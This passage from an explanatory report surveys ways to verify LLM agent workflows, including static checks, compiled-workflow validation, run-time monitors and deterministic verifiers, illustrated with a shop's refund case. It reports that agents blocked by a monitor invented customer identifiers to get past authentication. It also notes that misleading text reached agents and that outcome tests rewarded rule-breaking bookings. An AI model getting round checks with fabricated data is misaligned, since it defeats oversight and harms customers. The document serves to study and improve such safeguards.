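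These are small models, and stronger ones may extract requirements more reliably. Still, a shop that turns its returns policy into a central list of rules should have an employee check the list against the policy before any agent uses it, and keep the original wording where the agents can consult it.

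## What checks of end-to-end behaviour can establish

After an employee approves the list of refund rules, the shop still has to find out whether its agents follow them. Developers call many different checks "verification" and disagree about which deserve the name. Supporters of protocols prefer to prove properties of a workflow before it runs. Supporters of typed messages want code to test each record or decision, while supporters of outside tests trust only the agents' observed behaviour. Each check compares two things and can find only errors that make them differ.

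| Check | What it compares | Error it catches in Lee's refund | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static check of a workflow | The planned steps with a rule | A route to the payment that skips the inspection | An inspection in which the agent misjudges the parcel |
| Validation of a translated workflow | The compiled steps with the written policy | A step that accepts any warehouse report, even one that lists a broken seal | A mistake in the policy itself |
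| Test of two versions | Their results on the same cases | An updated payments agent that pays 120 dollars where the old one paid 50 | A mistake that both versions make |
| Run-time monitor | Each message with the rules and earlier messages | A second message that raises the limit to 120 dollars | A well-formed report that wrongly lists the seal as intact |
| Deterministic verifier | The final decision with a list of conditions | A payment of 60 dollars | A condition that never reached the list |
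| LLM checker | The final decision with the instruction, as a model reads them | A refund to a customer whose email admits breaking the seal | An opened box, if the checker also reads "unopened" as "unused" |
| Test of the outcome | What happened with what should have happened | A second payment to Lee | A correct payment that an agent made before the inspection |

### Checking a workflow before it runs

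A static check examines a workflow without running it. If a developer has laid out the refund as a graph of steps, a program can follow every route from the customer's request to the payment and report any that skips the inspection. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentProof, which does this for workflows from four agent frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule that required a person's approval. The second figure may overstate the problem, since not every workflow needs such approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

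The result covers every run that the graph allows, which no number of test runs could do. But the graph represents the inspection only as a node labelled "inspect parcel", so the result would hold even if the model doing the inspection approved every parcel. Proofs that a workflow can't deadlock also don't show whether the models in it do their tasks correctly.

### Whether a compiled workflow matches its source

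Most shops have their returns policy in prose, so somebody first has to turn it into a graph. COVENANT gives part of this job to a model, and its proof doesn't cover whether the model read the policy correctly. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, try to check that step as well. In their compiler, ARTIC, a model rewrites the prose as a series of steps. Each step declares which records it reads and writes, and explicit conditions determine which step comes next. ARTIC then validates the result in three passes:

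1. Ordinary code checks the form of the workflow. Among other things, every record that a step reads must exist on every route to that step. Suppose the workflow requests a warehouse report only for orders above 50 dollars, but a later step reads the report for every order. The code would find the route on which the report is missing.
2. A model compares the workflow with the policy one piece at a time. If the compiler has split a paragraph into two steps, the model judges whether the record between them is a sensible halfway point. It then compares each step with its own part of the paragraph. Similar rules cover branches and loops.
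3. The compiler carries out a *dry run*. It lists the conditions in the workflow and generates test cases, including some in which changing one condition changes the result. Models act out the original policy and the compiled workflow separately on each case, without seeing the correct answer, and the compiler looks for differences.

If any pass finds a mismatch, the compiler revises the workflow and tries again. In one medical example, the source text allowed patient referrals only from certain people, but the compiled workflow checked only whether a referral existed. The dry run included a referral from someone not entitled to make one, and the two simulations diverged there, which also showed where the workflow needed correcting.

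The formal goal is that the compiled workflow $W_c$ should do nothing that the source $W_n$ rules out. For matching starting records $s_n \sim s_c$, this means that

$$\langle W_c, s_c\rangle \Downarrow_\pi s'_c \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, s'_n:\ \langle W_n, s_n\rangle \Downarrow_\pi s'_n \ \text{ and }\ s'_n \sim s'_c.$$

The symbol $\Downarrow_\pi$ means that a model $\pi$, acting out the workflow, ends with the records on the right. The condition requires every outcome of the compiled version to be possible under the workflow, but not the reverse. If the policy lets the shop choose between cash and store credit, a compiled version that always gives store credit would pass.

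Xu and colleagues prove that if the pieces match, the wholes match, but a match depends on how the model $\pi$ interprets the text. If $\pi$ misinterprets "unopened" as "unused" in both simulations, the simulations will agree and the workflow will pass. The second and third passes are therefore a careful form of LLM checking that uses smaller questions and concrete cases.

### What the validation added

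Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 kinds of work, including customer service and patient intake. The table shows the average percentage of cases each model solved when it followed the original text, a Python program a coding agent had written from the text, or the workflow from ARTIC.

| Model running the workflow | Original text | Python program | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 73% | 85% |
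| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 72% | 85% |

The gain over the text averages 28 percentage points, and the gain over the Python program is 9 to 13. Little of this gain seems to come from the validation. The full system solved 22 of 25 medical cases, compared with 20 without the dry run and 18 without either the dry run or the piece-by-piece comparison. The score varied between 19 and 21 depending on which model compiled the workflow, so a difference of two cases could easily be chance. When the researchers kept the piece-by-piece comparison but stopped the compiler from splitting up difficult steps, the system solved 12 cases, no more than with the original text.

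A workflow can also pass validation and still make an agent perform worse. For warehouse inspections, Qwen3-235B solved 80 per cent of cases with the original text and 50 per cent with the compiled workflow. Xu and colleagues explain that such work depends on judgement. In another example, the source text requires the agent to use its experience to decide whether a mismatched business name is a typing error or a sign of fraud. The compiler can make this decision a separate step, but it can't determine the right choice.

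### Running two versions on the same cases

A dry run relies on a model to predict what a workflow would do. When two versions of a program can both run, developers can compare their behaviour directly. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) uses tests to make this comparison for software that agents have translated from one programming language into another. One agent runs the translated tests and lists the functions that no test reaches. It then writes extra tests for those functions in both languages and reports any failures to the translating agent. The original tests are also translated, so a mistake in a translated test could hide the same mistake in the program.

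Before updating the payments agent, the shop could run several hundred past returns through the old and new versions without sending real money. Staff would then review only the cases where the results differ and decide which result was right.

A single run of each version wouldn't be enough, because a language model can answer the same case differently from one run to the next. In Xu and colleagues' repeated runs, an agent with the original medical text solved about half of the cases on an average run but only 16 per cent ten times in a row. With the compiled workflow, the figures were 88 and 72 per cent. The shop would therefore have to compare repeated runs of the old version to learn how many disagreements to expect without any update.

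### Checking messages as agents send them

A run-time monitor can check cases that nobody has thought to test, because it works on live messages. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, designed one for agents that negotiate over A2A. The A2A specification covers how agents exchange offers but not whether the offers make sense. A proxy between the agents checks each message against a schema and a set of *invariants*, rules that must hold throughout the negotiation. For example, each offer must carry the next turn number, the two agents' shares of any item can't add up to more than the whole, and nobody can move the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the proxy returns it to the sender. If a message is legal but odd, such as an offer in which an agent asks for less than it did a turn earlier, the proxy forwards it with a note attached.

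In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of the good it preferred would earn them a combined 400 points, while an even split would earn 300. The efficiency of a deal is its combined points divided by 400. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations under the schema.

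| Model | Monitor | Deals reached | Average efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 30 | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 30 | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Off | 30 | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | On | 30 | 0.828 | 0.058 |

With the schema, the agents always reached a deal, so the monitor couldn't improve the deal rate, and it hardly changed average efficiency. It did make the smaller model's results much more consistent, but for Llama 4 Scout the change in spread is small enough to be chance. Albayaydh and Zhao don't report how many messages the monitor rejected, so it's difficult to tell how it made the results more consistent. Both models are old and fairly small.

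A deal can satisfy every invariant and still be a poor one. For example, an even split breaks no rule but wastes a quarter of the possible value. Similarly, the shop's monitor could reject a message that raises Lee's limit from $50 to $120, but it would forward a false report that the seal is intact.

### What happens after a monitor says no

Blocking a wrong action doesn't make an agent take the right one. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer service tasks in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and within the rules. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check, and invented others when those failed.

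Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study of two small open-weight models. Other monitors have done better. Agent-C, which they also describe, makes the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task-completion score rose from 66.1 to 70.6. XFlow also enforced rules with little effect on how many tasks its agents completed. How much a monitor reduces task completion probably depends on how capable the model is and whether it can find a permitted way to continue. For Lee's refund, a message that identifies the missing report should help the payments agent more than a bare refusal.

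### Right results for the wrong reasons

A test of the outcome can miss a broken rule, as it did when unconfirmed changes to airline bookings earned full reward.

Albayaydh and Zhao found a similar problem in an auction. Three agents bid for one item, which was worth 90 to one of them and at most 65 to the others. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an agent does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. With both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B, the right agent won in all 30 auctions. The winner bid exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

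Those bids did no harm because even 75 beats 65. If another agent had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90.

The software that reads the result can also be wrong. When the agents negotiated in free text, Albayaydh and Zhao's program counted three of the smaller model's 30 negotiations as failures. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts and found that two of the three had ended in clear agreements, which the program had missed because the agents hadn't put the word "ACCEPT" where it checked for it.

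### Code and a model judging the same decision

To prevent a wrong payment, something has to test the decision before the harness carries it out. Chen and colleagues compared two ways to do this, using their lists of quoted requirements and testable conditions. After one agent has written the list, two others propose parts of the decision and a fourth combines them. For the refund, the conditions might be

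$$\text{paid} \le 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{paid} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{seal} = \text{intact}.$$

Code discards any requirement whose quotation doesn't appear in the request, and later tests the final decision against every remaining requirement. If the decision fails, the agent gets one chance to correct it. If the new version also fails, the system does nothing.

An LLM checker was given the same list and decisions, but its verdict had no effect. With Qwen3-8B, 61 first decisions broke a requirement in runs where misleading text had reached one of the agents. The deterministic verifier caught 78.7 per cent of them and the LLM checker 59.0 per cent. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the LLM checker also raised 12 more false alarms than the verifier. The verifier's advantage may be specific to Qwen3-8B, since the other two models made only 4 and 11 such mistakes,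 too few for a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues also didn't try a stronger checker.

The code applied its conditions exactly, so it missed a wrong decision only when its list of requirements was wrong. To confirm this, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a perfect list, and no unsafe decision got through. That result was guaranteed, because the code was then testing the same conditions that the researchers used for scoring, but it does show that the remaining errors came from extracting the requirements. Even with the perfect list, the system took no action on 39.6 per cent of ordinary requests, because the agents still couldn't find a decision that satisfied every condition.

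### When the verifier makes things worse

Signatures stopped tampering with a finished list, but errors already in the list affected the results even without an attacker. The next table compares the signed list with plain JSON messages and no verifier. A decision is unsafe if the system carried it out even though it broke a requirement. In the remaining cases, the system did nothing or failed to produce a usable list.

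| Model | Requests | Unsafe, plain JSON | Unsafe, signed list | Correct, plain JSON | Correct, signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 56.2% | 14.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 2.8% | 11.1% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 36 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 77.8% |

With Qwen3-8B, the verifier prevented most unsafe decisions, but mostly by replacing wrong actions with no action, so the system got no more requests right. The other two models rarely broke a requirement when they used plain JSON. With the signed list, each broke one on three more requests, which could be chance. The verifier was enforcing conditions that the model had extracted wrongly, so it could reject a correct decision, and the "correction" could then break the real requirement. Both models also made fewer correct decisions, which is less likely to be chance, particularly for gpt-oss-20b, which went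 from 35 to 23. It produced no usable list in 8 of its 36 runs.

Exact quotations didn't prevent most of these errors. Of the 139 requirements that the system kept from Qwen3-8B's lists, 54 were really preferences. If Lee had written "I'd prefer to have the money by Friday", the model could quote the sentence exactly and still list it as a requirement, which would block a refund on Saturday.

Chen and colleagues therefore designed a stricter check of the list itself. A requirement can be mandatory only if its sentence contains a word such as "must" or "only", and the system refuses the request if any sentence with such a word is missing from the list. On their recorded runs, this check would have refused 45.8 per cent of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b and 11.1 per cent with gpt-oss-20b.

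Only 5 of the 34 requests that the check refused across the three models would have had a correct result, so the refusals did less harm than one might think from the percentages. Of the rest, 16 would have led to an unsafe decision and 13 to no decision. With the check, unsafe decisions fell from 17 to 1 in 120 requests. However, the researchers took some of the words that the check looks for from the templates that produced the requests, so it would probably do worse on emails from real customers. It also doesn't compare the numbers in a condition with those in the quotation, so a list that quoted "at most 50 dollars" next to the condition $\text{paid} \le 500$ could pass.

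### Plans that agents make as they go

A static check needs a finished workflow, and many agents never have one because they reassess the situation after each action before choosing the next. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents, and found none that guarantees before execution that a plan made this way will be safe. ZipperGen can check a workflow that a model writes at run time, but only because the model finishes writing it before any of it runs.

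A monitor can test an agent's next action but not the actions it hasn't chosen yet. Suppose the planning agent emails Lee to promise a refund by Friday. The warehouse then reports a broken seal, which rules out a refund under the shop's policy. The shop now has to break either its promise or its policy, although every action so far was allowed. To prevent this, a check would have to cover the possible consequences of the promise, and the number of possible continuations grows very quickly with each step.

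Dantas and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. Developers could verify a set of templates in advance, and the harness would accept only plans that fit one of them. Alternatively, software could build the graph while the agent works and check each new step against the graph so far. Only one reviewer selected the survey's 38 studies, and a later search found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed, so there may have been more progress than it shows.

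Even a guarantee for every possible plan would cover only the rules that somebody had written down. A proof shows that a plan $\pi$ satisfies a formal specification $\varphi$, written $\pi \models \varphi$. The shop also needs to know whether $\varphi$ is what it meant. "At most 50 dollars" could become either of these:

$$\varphi_1:\ \text{paid} \le 50 \qquad\qquad \varphi_2:\ \text{price} > 50 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{paid} = 0.$$

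$\varphi_1$ sets a cap and $\varphi_2$ a cut-off, so paying Lee 50 dollars for the 120-dollar headphones satisfies $\varphi_1$ but breaks $\varphi_2$. If the shop meant $\varphi_2$, it would lose 50 dollars on each such payment, even with a correct proof that the payments agent always obeys $\varphi_1$.

Another proof can't settle which one the shop meant either. Proving that $\varphi_1$ matches the shop's intention would require a formal statement of that intention, and the same doubt would apply to that statement. Models also get the meaning wrong much more often than the form. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language had valid syntax, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. Current models probably do better than GPT-4o, which is long out of date, but a proof can't show which of their translations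 are wrong.

People can still gather evidence about what a specification should contain. In another study in the survey, accuracy rose from 44.4 to 86.1 per cent when users could clear up ambiguities in the translation. Software can help by searching for a case where two candidate specifications give different results. For the refund, it would find something like Lee's 120-dollar order, and an employee could say what should happen to it. If both candidates allowed a refund for opened but unused headphones, the search would not find that case, so nobody would ask the employee about it.
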